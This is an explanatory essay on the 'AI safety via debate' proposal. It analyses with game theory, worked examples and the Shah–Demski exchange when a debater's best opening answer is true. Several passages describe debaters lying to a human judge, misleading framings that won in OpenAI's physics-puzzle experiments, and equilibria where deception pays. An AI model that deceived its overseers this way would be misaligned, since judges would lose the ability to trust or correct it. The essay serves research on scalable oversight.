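# Why the first debater's best opening answer in AI debate is claimed to be true

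## The debate game and the claim about the first answer

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set it out in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. Two systems answer the same question and argue over their answers in front of a human judge. Training rewards the system the judge declares the winner, whether or not its answer is true. The reasoning is that a false answer gives the opponent something to attack, so a system should do best by opening with a true one. This argument rests on assumptions about the rules of the game and about the judge.

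### The judge's problem

Training on human feedback needs a person who can tell good output from bad. In the easiest tasks, such as labelling images, the person can do the task and the system can learn by imitation. In harder tasks, the person can't do the task but can recognise success on sight. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. They compare these two kinds of task to the complexity classes P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. In still harder tasks, the answer may be too complicated for the person to judge, or its flaw may be too subtle to notice.

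*AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the paper, gives the example of an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example of an agent that has completed a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might have computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then written up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the finished project directly.

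A second AI system could point out flaws in the first one's work. But the human judge may be no better at assessing an alleged flaw than at assessing the original answer, and the allegation may be wrong. Debate lets the first system reply to the allegation, the second reply to that, and so on until the dispute comes down to something the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice who cannot tell whether a move by the program AlphaZero is good can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best countermove, then for the best answer to that, and so on until the game ends, and then count the score.

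### The rules of the game

The simplest version of debate in the 2018 paper has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

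The paper also suggests an instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Truth enters the game only through this instruction, and the judge can act only on what seems true once the debate is over. Unlike lawyers or competitive debaters, who have to defend a given position, these debaters choose what to argue for, so it makes sense to ask what answer a debater would choose.

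According to Irving and colleagues, the system can stop at step 2 after training. A user asks a question and the system answers without an opponent, though it could still simulate a debate internally to improve the answer. The statements and the verdict exist to produce a training signal. Correct verdicts in every training debate are therefore not enough, because if the first debater keeps opening with false answers and losing, the user still gets a false answer. The method works only if the prospect of losing changes the debater's opening answer.

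### Optimal play

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a two-player zero-sum game as one in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If Alice, the first debater, wins 70% of the time, then Bob, the second, wins 30%, and anything that raises her share lowers his. Irving and colleagues want debate to be zero-sum. They consider rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but reject the idea because the two could then collude on lies that sound consistent.

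A player's strategy specifies a choice for every situation the player might face. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a debate, optimal play means that each debater makes the choice that maximises its chance of winning, given that the other will do the same. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's minimax rule, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains it, a player in a zero-sum game rates each option by the worst the opponent can do in response and takes the option whose worst case is least bad.

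When players move one at a time and see every earlier move, backward induction finds optimal play. It replaces the last decision in the game with the result of what the player making it would choose, then repeats this on the shortened game until it reaches the opening move. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Backward Induction* proves that this procedure always yields a Nash equilibrium in a game with finitely many positions.

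The same course chapter has a two-move example, a version of the game called matching pennies. Player 1 shows heads or tails. Player 2 sees this, then shows heads or tails, and wins if the two match. The analysis starts with Player 2, whose best reply is always to match. Both of Player 1's openings therefore lose, so Player 1 has no reason to prefer one to the other. Player 2 can always win because they see Player 1's choice before moving. If both players showed their coins at the same time, each could guarantee an even chance of winning by choosing at random.

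To apply this to debate it helps to separate the answers from the arguments, as Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, do in a later formal model. Fix Alice's answer *a* and Bob's answer *b*. What remains is a game of argument and counterargument, and all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected result, which game theorists call its value. Write W(*a*, *b*) for Alice's chance of winning when both sides argue as well as possible from there. If Bob sees *a* before choosing, he will pick whichever *b* makes that chance smallest. So the value of Alice's answer is

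V(*a*) = the minimum of W(*a*, *b*) over all of Bob's possible answers *b*,

and her best opening is the answer with the highest V. Nothing in this formula mentions truth. A true answer comes out on top only if Bob's replies do more damage to false answers than to true ones.

### Alaska, Bali and Hawaii

The paper's example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. A person who hears only Alice's answer can't tell whether somewhere better exists.

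Assuming the judge can correctly rank any two destinations and the debate ends after Alice and Bob have each named one, Bob wins by naming a better destination whenever Alice doesn't name the best. The paper therefore concludes that "Alice only wins by starting with the best destination." In the notation above, V(Alaska) is zero because Bob can reply with Bali, and V is also zero for every other destination that has a better alternative. The paper draws a similar conclusion about a debate over how many prime numbers lie below some limit.

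Only Alice needs to name the best destination, because Bob can win with any destination that beats hers. For example, he can win with Bali against Alaska even if Hawaii is better than both. So in this simple game, a winning answer is guaranteed to be right only if it is the first answer.

Only an unusually good judge could rank every pair of destinations from their names alone, so the rest of the example assumes a judge who can't. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again. The debate continues until one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's own confidence is no reason to stop,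 since the judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's answer and sure of Alaska one statement later.

Here the judge's ranking no longer settles which destination is better, so the debaters' arguments have to. For every inferior destination Alice might open with, Bob needs a line of argument that survives her replies and leaves the judge with the right comparison. The passport story shows what one such line might look like, but not that Bob always has one. The paper's sentence about Alice also comes before the passport story, while the assumption about ranking still holds.

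Irving and colleagues then change Alice's second statement so that, instead of raising the passport, she drops Alaska and says Hawaii. They write that Bob should now win, because Bali was a sufficient counterargument to Alaska. This seems harsh, since Hawaii is warm and in the United States, and may well be the best of the three. People in an ordinary conversation are supposed to change their minds when they hear something better, and Irving and colleagues concede that a rule against switching answers is unnatural by that standard. They defend the rule as meant for equilibrium, where both debaters already use their best arguments, so a debater who switches has admitted defeat.

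A simpler reason to hold Alice to her first answer is how people would use the trained system. A user who asked her the question would be told Alaska and never hear the correction. If Alice could open with Alaska and still win by switching, a poor first answer would not hurt her chances of winning.

The ban on switching also keeps the debate short. The full case for a destination is a tree of points and counterpoints, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers and the fact that it is February, and no judge could read all of it. A debate follows a single path through the tree, and the paper treats that path as evidence about the whole tree because strong opponents chose it.

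In step 2 of the formal rules, the debaters state their answers, but the rules don't specify whether Bob hears Alice's answer before giving his own. In the vacation example he does, since "a better destination" is a reply to hers. The reasoning about Alice's first answer depends on this order. Kovařík and Carey instead have both debaters answer simultaneously, and mention answering in turn only as an extension.

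### The central claim

Outside the vacation example, the paper bases the usefulness of debate on its central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One rule favours this, because a debater who has made several arguments loses if the opponent exposes a flaw in just one. A liar therefore has to defend every argument, while the opponent can attack the weakest. The paper warns that human judges may find this rule counterintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the second, the judge may still believe the first.

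Irving and colleagues write that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical matter, and they do not present it as a theorem. If it is true, they write, "we can hope" that in all Nash equilibria both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that training can find such equilibria and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. One of their worries is that the judge may already believe a false answer when Alice gives it, and that nothing Bob says will change the judge's mind. OpenAI said in its announcement that debate is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements.

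Later work has proved more about some versions of the game, but evidence is still needed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list honesty at equilibrium as a requirement for debate rules and say it is unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power. Li and colleagues have since designed rules that make honest and correct play a dominant strategy (one that does best whatever the opponent does), but only for problems that split into smaller ones in a way that tolerates small errors.

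Results with real judges are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a weaker judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones more accurately after a debate than after seeing the answer alone. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests otherwise for AI judges, but the paper's results vary by model. Before any adjustment for the judge's prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

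The hope about equilibria is also broader than the sentence about vacations, since it covers everything both debaters say and not only Alice's opening. The vacation sentence can be true even if the hope is not met. Suppose Alice opens with a true answer that wins against every possible reply. Bob then loses whatever he says, so a reward for winning gives him no reason to prefer an honest reply to a dishonest one. Bob could therefore lie in equilibrium, and Alice's first answer would still be true provided that every false opening gave her a lower chance of winning.

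## The argument from refutable lies to a true first answer

Whether Alice opens truthfully depends on how her true openings fare compared with her false ones. The argument that she will open truthfully has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Alice may open with any answer, and at least one of the answers available to her is true.
2. She opens with an answer whose value V(*a*), her chance of winning under optimal play, is as high as possible.
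3. The most valuable true answer has a higher value than the most valuable false answer.
4. So Alice opens with a true answer.

Premise 1 describes the rules, and premise 2 defines optimal play when only winning is rewarded. Most of the difficulty lies in premise 3. If the most valuable false answer has a higher value than any true one, Alice opens with it. If a true answer and a false one tie for the highest value, the reward gives her no reason to choose the true one. Kovařík and Carey allow for such ties by calling a debate "truth promoting" only if every optimal way of playing it leads the judge to an accurate answer.

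Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is a reason to expect false answers to have low values. But Premise 3 compares the values of false and true answers, and the central claim doesn't establish how high the values of true answers are.

### Lies that usually lose

The simpler condition that every lie loses more often than it wins is neither sufficient nor necessary for a true opening, so it cannot replace premise 3. Suppose a question has four possible answers, two true and two false. The table gives invented values for each answer in three situations.

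| Alice's opening | Starting values | Weaker truth | Stronger lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable truth | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Truth that is hard to explain | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Clever lie | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Crude lie | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Best opening** | Explainable truth | Clever lie | Explainable truth |

With the starting values, both lies lose more often than they win, and Alice does best with the explainable truth. The truth that is hard to explain has a lower value than the clever lie, but this doesn't change the result because Alice needs only one good true answer.

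In the "weaker truth" column, the value of the explainable truth drops to 0.40, perhaps because the judge can't follow the explanation or the debate ends before Alice finishes it. Neither lie has improved, and both still lose more often than they win. But the clever lie is now Alice's best opening, because it has a 45% chance of winning, the explainable truth has only a 40% chance, and the rules don't let her decline to answer. An optimal player always chooses the answer with the higher value rather than mixing answers in proportion to their chances of winning, so with a lead of only five percentage points, every user who asks the question gets the lie.

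In the "stronger lie" column, the clever lie wins 60% of its debates, but Alice still opens with the explainable truth because it wins 80%. So even if a lie wins more often than it loses, an optimal debater won't choose it when a true answer has a higher win rate.

Li and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Alice claims that most published papers on a topic support a certain statistical assumption, and says that two thirds do. If at most half do, she must have misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the papers she counts as support. Bob challenges a random paper from the ones she counts, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. The lie could therefore win a single debate up to three times in four, but an honest Alice always wins, so honesty is still her better opening. Li and colleagues repeat the debate many times to make sure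 that Bob catches the lie.

### When the true side has more evidence

Two formal models show what could give a true answer the advantage. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models two debaters who know the correct answer and commit to their answers in turn, the second after hearing the first. If they disagree, they spend a fixed number of rounds presenting evidence for their own answers, and the judge then picks the answer that seems more probable. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to an answer's score if the answer is false and 1 + λ if it is true. λ measures how much easier it is to support the truth than a falsehood, and it can be negative. The debate lasts long enough for this difference to outweigh whatever the judge believed at the start.

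The analysis works backwards from the second debater's reply. If λ is positive, the true answer wins any disagreement, so the second debater will agree with a true answer and contradict a false one. When the debaters agree, the judge picks a winner at random. The first debater therefore wins half the time by telling the truth and never wins by lying, so both debaters tell the truth. If λ is negative, the same reasoning leads both debaters to give the false answer.

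Sornwanee also gives the debaters a slight preference about whether the user ends up with the right answer. With two debaters, this preference doesn't change the outcome. They still open with the truth when λ is positive and with the falsehood when λ is negative, whether they would slightly like the user to be right or wrong.

The assumption behind a positive λ is common. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) write that the idea behind staging a debate is that the party on the right side will generally have more and better arguments. They then ask how a judge could turn this advantage into a correct verdict. In their main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly coincided with higher or lower economic productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each may submit four historical examples, which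 the politician checks. One economist has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8. Both can easily find four, so the politician cannot tell from the eight valid examples which side has more.

One of their solutions is to rank all possible submissions at random, announce the ranking, and declare the economist with the higher-ranked submission the winner. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32, but only 70 ways to choose four from 8, so the economist with fewer examples wins only about 0.2% of the time, even though the ranking has nothing to do with wages or productivity. The rule favours whichever side has more examples to choose from, so it would favour the wrong side just as strongly if that side had more examples because the true conclusion happened to be poorly documented.

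In both models, debaters support their own side but cannot rebut the other side's evidence. A true answer therefore leads only if it starts with the better supply of evidence. Irving and colleagues hope for more, because they expect that Bob can defeat a well-supported false answer by finding what is wrong with it.

### Yes/no questions and Theorem 1

The argument is simplest for yes/no questions. Suppose that Bob must argue for the answer Alice doesn't choose, and that the rules for arguing each answer are the same for both debaters. One answer then wins whenever the other loses, so if the false answer wins 45% of the time, the true answer wins 55%. This rules out the "weaker truth" situation, where every answer loses more often than it wins.

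*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds this into its definition of a working debate. Completeness requires that when the answer is yes, an honest debater for yes wins more than half the time, whatever the opponent does. Soundness requires an honest debater for no to win more than half the time when the answer is no.

If nothing depends on chance, each position's value is either a certain win or a certain loss. In a finite win-or-lose game where both players see every move, one side can always force a win, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* traces to Ernst Zermelo in 1913. Backward induction shows this by working back from the finished debates and marking every position as a win for one side or the other. The side marked at the start can win whatever the other side does.

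This argument doesn't show that the winning side is the true one. If the judge always votes yes, for example, the yes side can force a win on every question. The true side can always force a win only if the judge is suitable, and Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper proves that such a judge exists for a large class of questions.

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, which reads the question and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. In the shortest case, Alice makes one statement *x*, Bob makes one reply *y*, and H decides. Alice can force a win exactly when this formula is true:

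There is an *x* such that, for all *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes.

Alice's turn is written as "there is" because she needs only one good statement, and Bob's as "for all" because her statement has to survive every reply. A longer debate gives a longer formula, in which "there is" and "for all" alternate as the debaters do. Logicians have long used games of this kind to explain truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sentence of first-order logic is true exactly when the player who chooses at each "there is" has a winning strategy.

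So if someone can translate a question into an alternating formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes, the yes side can force a win exactly when it is right. A textbook theorem guarantees such a translation for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve, in any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This leads almost immediately to Theorem 1, that for any problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge under which optimal play gives the right answer, in a debate whose length is also at most a fixed power of the question's length.

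Debate can be compared to Go. Deciding whether the first player can win from a given position is a problem in PSPACE when the number of turns is limited, and two debaters who disagree about the answer can settle it by playing the game out.

In Theorem 1 Alice always argues for yes, even when the answer is no and she is bound to lose. To draw a conclusion about her choice of answer, we also need the no side to have a forced win whenever no is correct. It does, because if no statement *x* survives every reply, then for every *x* there is some *y* that makes H say no, and Bob can always give that reply. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) write out the conditions for both sides and point out that they are complementary, so the honest side can always force the correct verdict. If Alice can choose her side, and takes over the turns that go with it,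 the true side has a value of 1 and the false side a value of 0, so she chooses the true side.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, analyse a version of debate in which Alice instead speaks first whichever side she picks. A badly designed judge could then let her win with either answer or with neither. For instance, she wins with either if the judge adopts whatever answer her first statement names, and loses with both if the judge adopts whatever answer her opponent's last statement names. Lechner and colleagues rule out both cases by requiring that, for every question, the first speaker can force a win with the true answer but not with the false one. A first speaker who knows the judge's rule and plays optimally will then always propose the true answer.

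Theorem 1 assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The honest side has a winning statement available at every turn, but finding it may require simulating an exponential number of computing steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) treat this as a serious limitation and design debates that require far less computation from the honest side.

The other assumption is that the judge never makes a mistake. The theorem also lets us choose the judge to suit the problem. In practice, the judge is a person with fixed abilities, and we have to find out whether the true side can force a win with that person judging. Irving and colleagues therefore describe their complexity results as analogies. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) tentatively suggests that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for judges below it, because arguments amplify a weak judge's biases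 as readily as a strong judge's reasoning.

### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. Each possible count is either right or wrong, even though the question isn't yes/no, and the debate reduces a wrong count to a false claim about a single number. For example, the primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, so the correct count is 6.

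Alice states how many primes the range contains. She then splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. Bob picks the half he wants to dispute, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge tests whether that number is prime. Alice loses if she was wrong about that number or if her counts failed to add up at any point. Otherwise she wins.

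Suppose Alice says 7. One way the debate could go is as follows.

| Range under dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 |

Alice's count of 4 for the numbers from 0 to 7 is right, so Bob disputes her count of 3 for the numbers from 8 to 15. She has to split those 3 primes between the ranges 8 to 11 and 12 to 15. She correctly gives the lower range one prime, 11, which leaves her claiming two primes from 12 to 15 when there is only one. Bob disputes that count. She correctly counts 13 as a prime, so she has to claim that either 14 or 15 is prime too. In the table she picks 15, Bob disputes it, and the judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5. If she had picked 14, the judge would have found that it is 2 times 7.

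Alice could have put the error elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes from 0 to 7 and two from 8 to 15, but Bob could still have found it. If a total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must also be wrong, so Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If Alice returns to the true counts partway through, her numbers stop adding up, and the judge can see this by adding them.

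Suppose Alice opens with 6 and gives the true count at every step. If Bob disputes the same ranges as before, she gives the counts in the right-hand column, and the debate ends with her correctly denying that 15 is prime. If he disputes 0 to 7 instead, she correctly counts two primes from 0 to 3 and two from 4 to 7. Bob makes four choices of half, so the debate can end at any of sixteen numbers, and he cannot win because Alice is right about all of them. The value of 6 is therefore 1, and the value of every other count is 0.

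The number of steps grows slowly with the size of the range. There are more than 10<sup>30</sup> numbers below 2<sup>100</sup>, but the debate needs only 100 halvings to narrow them to one, which is the only number the judge tests. The debaters do most of the computation. To know which half to dispute, Bob has to know the true count in ranges far too large for the judge to search, which is why the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

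The example also shows that the argument depends on an error-free judge. If the judge wrongly believes 15 is prime but is right about every other number, the judge's beliefs imply that there are seven primes below 16. Alice can then open with 7, give the counts in the middle column of the table, and win whatever Bob chooses. If she opens with 6, Bob can steer the debate to a number on which she and the judge disagree, and she loses even if she has told the truth throughout. One mistaken belief has changed the value of the true answer, 6, from 1 to 0 and the value of the false answer, 7, from 0 to 1.

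### Better answers and exposed flaws

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins by exposing an error in Alice's count and doesn't have to say how many primes there are. In the vacation example, Alice proposed Alaska, and Bob could win by proposing Bali without finding anything false in what she had said. These two ways of defeating an answer lead to different conclusions about the answer that survives.

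If Bob wins by offering a better answer, Alice avoids losing only if no other answer beats hers. The argument then shows that her opening is the best one available. A true answer can still lose. For example, "between five and ten" is a true answer to the question about primes, but Bob can beat it with "six".

"Best" here means best according to the judge, so the judge's ranking has to be trustworthy. If the judge ranks destinations by how attractive they look in photographs, Alice's winning answer is the most photogenic destination. The ranking also must not be circular. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii, Bob has a winning reply to each of these three openings, and Alice can't choose among them by trying to avoid a loss.

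If Bob has to expose a flaw to win, Alice can safely give any answer in which he can't show the judge one. If the judge accepts every real flaw Bob points out and rejects every invented one, those answers are the true ones. But a true answer may not be very useful. In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues describe, "fewer than sixteen" is true and Bob can find no flaw in it, so Alice would have no reason to say "six" instead. They avoid this by asking for an exact count, which leaves only one true answer. A question such as where to go on vacation doesn't restrict the answers this way, and "somewhere you will enjoy" would be very hard to refute.

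The central claim about refuting lies is about flaws in an answer, so it supports the conclusion that Alice's opening is true. The claim that Alice wins only with the best destination is about whether there are better answers. The suggested instruction to the judge, to reward the most useful true thing, covers both, as does the hypothesis in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that optimal play results in "true, useful answers".

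A judge may have to weigh usefulness against accuracy. Suppose Alice says "between five and ten" and Bob says "seven". Bob's answer is more precise but wrong. A judge who cares mostly about precision may prefer it, while a judge who cares mostly about errors will side with Alice once she points out Bob's error. Irving and colleagues note that when play is close to optimal but not perfect, the debaters' behaviour depends critically on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out. At optimal play, the conflict disappears if Alice can defend "six", which is both precise and correct. If she can't, she has to choose between a vague but true answer and a precise but false one, and her choice will depend on which the judge is more likely to reward.

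## Why some true answer must also be defensible

Suppose Bob can talk the judge out of any answer. Every false opening answer then loses, as Irving and colleagues hope, but so does every true one. Alice is like the player in matching pennies who has to show her coin first. She loses whatever she says, so the reward gives her no reason to prefer a true answer. She also has no reason to prefer one if Bob's objections work half the time, as long as they work equally often against true and false answers.

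So the claim requires both that false answers be refutable and that at least one true answer be defensible, meaning that Alice can meet every objection to it before the debate ends.

These two requirements correspond to soundness (false claims fail) and completeness (true claims succeed), which the previous section introduced for yes/no questions. If a debate meets both as Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) define them, then under optimal play a true opening wins more than half the time and a false one less than half, which gives premise 3.

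Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, because all of Alice's openings can have the same value when only one of them holds. This happens if the judge always sides with Bob, which makes the debate perfectly sound, or always sides with Alice, which makes it perfectly complete.

Some protocols offer stronger soundness than others. Li and colleagues contrast their own protocol, in which honesty is a dominant strategy, with the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), where Bob has a winning strategy against each of Alice's dishonest strategies but may need a different one each time. This difference doesn't affect the value of Alice's opening, because optimal play already assumes that Bob finds his best reply. But the earlier protocol is also sound only on average over a range of questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* accordingly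 counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly, so her best opening could still be false on a few questions.

### Bad arguments and their defeaters

In his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski tries to justify debate from an assumption about bad arguments. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome is terrible by a person's own values, there is always some way to explain why to that person. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He thinks the hypothesis is neither clearly true nor clearly false, but reasonable, because it is hard to say what violating our values would mean if nobody could ever explain the violation to us.

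If people had a trustworthy source of defeaters, they could hear the case against each proposal and avoid the terrible ones. But an AI trained to argue against proposals would learn to argue against good ones too, and people would have no independent way to tell real defeaters from fake ones. Demski therefore adds that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own, and so on at every level, so someone could always explain to the judge what is wrong with a bad argument.

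Demski's judge makes mistakes but can correct them. In his example, a person uses an AI system to find a short route through a list of cities. The person approves any route the system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance, but will see the mistake once someone explains it. In Theorem 1 the judge makes no mistakes, and extra rounds of debate allow it to settle harder questions, whereas Demski wants the extra rounds mainly to correct the judge's errors.

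His assumption makes false answers refutable. If Alice recommends a long route and calls it peaceful, Bob can point out the distance. But suppose Alice recommends the shortest route and Bob objects that it is undemocratic. This is a bad objection, so Alice has a defeater for it. Bob may then raise a bad objection to her defeater, which she can answer with another defeater, and the assumption doesn't imply that this ever stops.

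Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised this problem in the comments, arguing that at least some honest arguments must have no defeater. Otherwise every statement has a reply that beats it, and nothing in the game separates honest statements from dishonest ones. For any honest strategy, some partly dishonest strategy would do just as well, so no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium.

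Demski had been assuming that honest arguments have no *honest* defeaters. They could still have dishonest ones, and a debater who is rewarded for winning can use either kind. He also preferred to assume that almost every argument has a convincing reply, but that misleading replies to good arguments are harder to find than honest replies to bad ones. This difference might help during training, but under optimal play it doesn't matter how hard a reply is to find. Demski agreed that, under this assumption, nothing would distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one for sufficiently smart players.

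### Shah's proof

Shah's own argument for a true opening uses an assumption about good answers. Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. In its strong form, a person can find the right way to split any question. Debate needs only the form that Shah calls weak factored cognition, in which a suitable way of splitting the question exists and the debaters have to find it. For every question with a correct answer, there must be a tree of claims such that:

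- the judge can check each claim at the bottom directly;
- at every higher level, the judge can see that a claim is right if the claims below it are right;
- the judge never accepts a wrong claim when the claims given in support of it are right.

The correct count in the prime-counting debate has a tree like this, with the total at the top and sixteen single numbers at the bottom.

Now suppose Alice opens with the true answer and the debate can go on for as long as necessary. Shah's proof that she wins has four steps:

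1. Alice states her answer and the claims directly below it in the tree.
2. Bob must dispute one of these claims or concede.
3. If he disputes a claim, Alice supports it with the claims below it, so each dispute takes the debate one level down.
4. The tree is finite, so the debate eventually reaches a claim at the bottom, which the judge checks and finds to be true.

Alice always wins this way, so no other strategy can do better, and honesty is an equilibrium strategy for her. If both debaters choose their answers at the same time, then by a similar argument an honest debater has at least an even chance of winning.

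The four steps establish completeness, but a false opening would be just as good for Alice if it also always won. The judge's third property can rule this out. If Alice's answer is false, then either one of her supporting claims is false or the judge will reject the step from those claims to her answer. Bob can then trace the falsehood through her supporting claims, as he does in the prime-counting debate, until the judge can check it. This only works if Alice can't keep splitting claims forever. Shah adds a similar condition, suggesting that the honest equilibrium is the only one if the trees end.

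### Can the judge settle the last claim?

A judge may be able to settle a claim without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof that runs to thousands of pages of unfamiliar mathematics. The debaters eventually narrow it to one inference, that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A person who knows some basic mathematics but none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows.

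Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't, and the opponent might fail to expose it. Some sound reasoning also relies on concepts that people can't reduce to rules, or on methods that the judge has never met. To use such a method, Alice would first have to convince the judge that it works, which may be impossible. A true answer could then lack a suitable tree for Alice's judge even if it has one for a better judge.

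### Does Bob have to attack Alice's argument?

In step 2 of the proof, Bob either disputes one of Alice's claims or gives up. Demski objected that Bob could build a rival argument instead. In Demski's example, Alice says that 2 + 2 is 4 and supports this by splitting the sum into 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Bob ignores all three claims and says that 2 + 2 is 5, arguing that 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less.

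Bob's step from 2 + 3 = 6 to 2 + 2 = 5 is valid. If Alice disputes that 2 + 3 = 6, Bob can defend it by saying that 2 + 4 = 7, and defend that by saying that 2 + 5 = 8. A real judge would add 2 and 2, but the example stands for questions the judge can't check directly. The debate soon ends in Alice's favour if it follows her tree, but if it follows Bob's, it can go on forever without reaching a claim at the bottom of the tree. When Alice asks which of her claims is wrong, Bob can reply that her argument may be enormous, with the flaw hidden somewhere in it.

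Demski accepted Shah's proof on the further condition that the debate must follow Alice's claims. If the debate had no length limit, he would also have accepted a rule forcing debaters to answer questions, because Alice could then ask Bob how large his argument is and hold him to the answer. Shah thought that leaving Alice's claims unchallenged already counted against Bob. How much it should count depends on what the judge concludes from a missing challenge, which the next section covers.

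Shah preferred rules that make each debater respond to the other's argument. He pointed to a set of rules from Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in *Writeup*, an account of the debate experiments they ran at OpenAI in 2019. Under these rules, both debaters present an argument and raise objections, and the next round is about one of the objections. Demski noticed that this doesn't solve the problem. The rules don't specify how to choose the objection, and Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose, to be cautious. Bob could therefore steer the debate into his own endless argument. Shah suggested following both arguments in parallel, which would double the work.

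Limiting Bob to attacking Alice's argument would have a drawback when Alice is lying. Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The dishonest debater often split the problem up in a misleading way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this framework than when they presented their own argument. In theory, the judge in Shah's proof would reject the step from true claims to a false answer. The human judges apparently didn't do so reliably, which is one reason the rules let both debaters present their own argument as well as attack their opponent's.

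### Debates that end before the tree does

Real debates have a limited length. Suppose the shallowest tree for Alice's true answer has twelve levels below the answer and the debate allows ten disputes. If Bob disputes a claim on the deepest branch each time, the debate ends two levels before it reaches a claim the judge can check. Alice has told the truth throughout, but whether she wins depends on how the judge assesses an unfinished argument.

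A length limit can also help a liar, who can choose an argument deep enough that Bob runs out of turns before he reaches the false claim at the bottom. The limit may therefore lower the value of a true answer and raise the value of a false one. To extend his proof to debates with at most *N* levels, Shah would need every question to have a tree at most *N* levels deep, which he says is presumably false. Even a shallow tree may not be enough if the true answer is a conjunction that is hard to prove. A later section returns to this case.

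### The last word

If every statement has a convincing reply, whoever speaks last wins. In a debate with a fixed number of turns, the same debater always wins. If the debate stops at random, each debater has roughly an even chance of winning. Either way, the value of Alice's opening doesn't depend on whether it is true.

Shah distinguishes three situations. If convincing replies never run out, both honesty and dishonesty can be equilibria. If they always run out before the debate ends, the honest debater gives the last convincing reply and honesty always wins. If most arguments run out but a few go on forever, honesty is usually the better strategy, though a debater can sometimes do equally well by lying. To check whether replies run out with real judges, Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still reverses that opinion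 at the end of the debate, debate isn't working.

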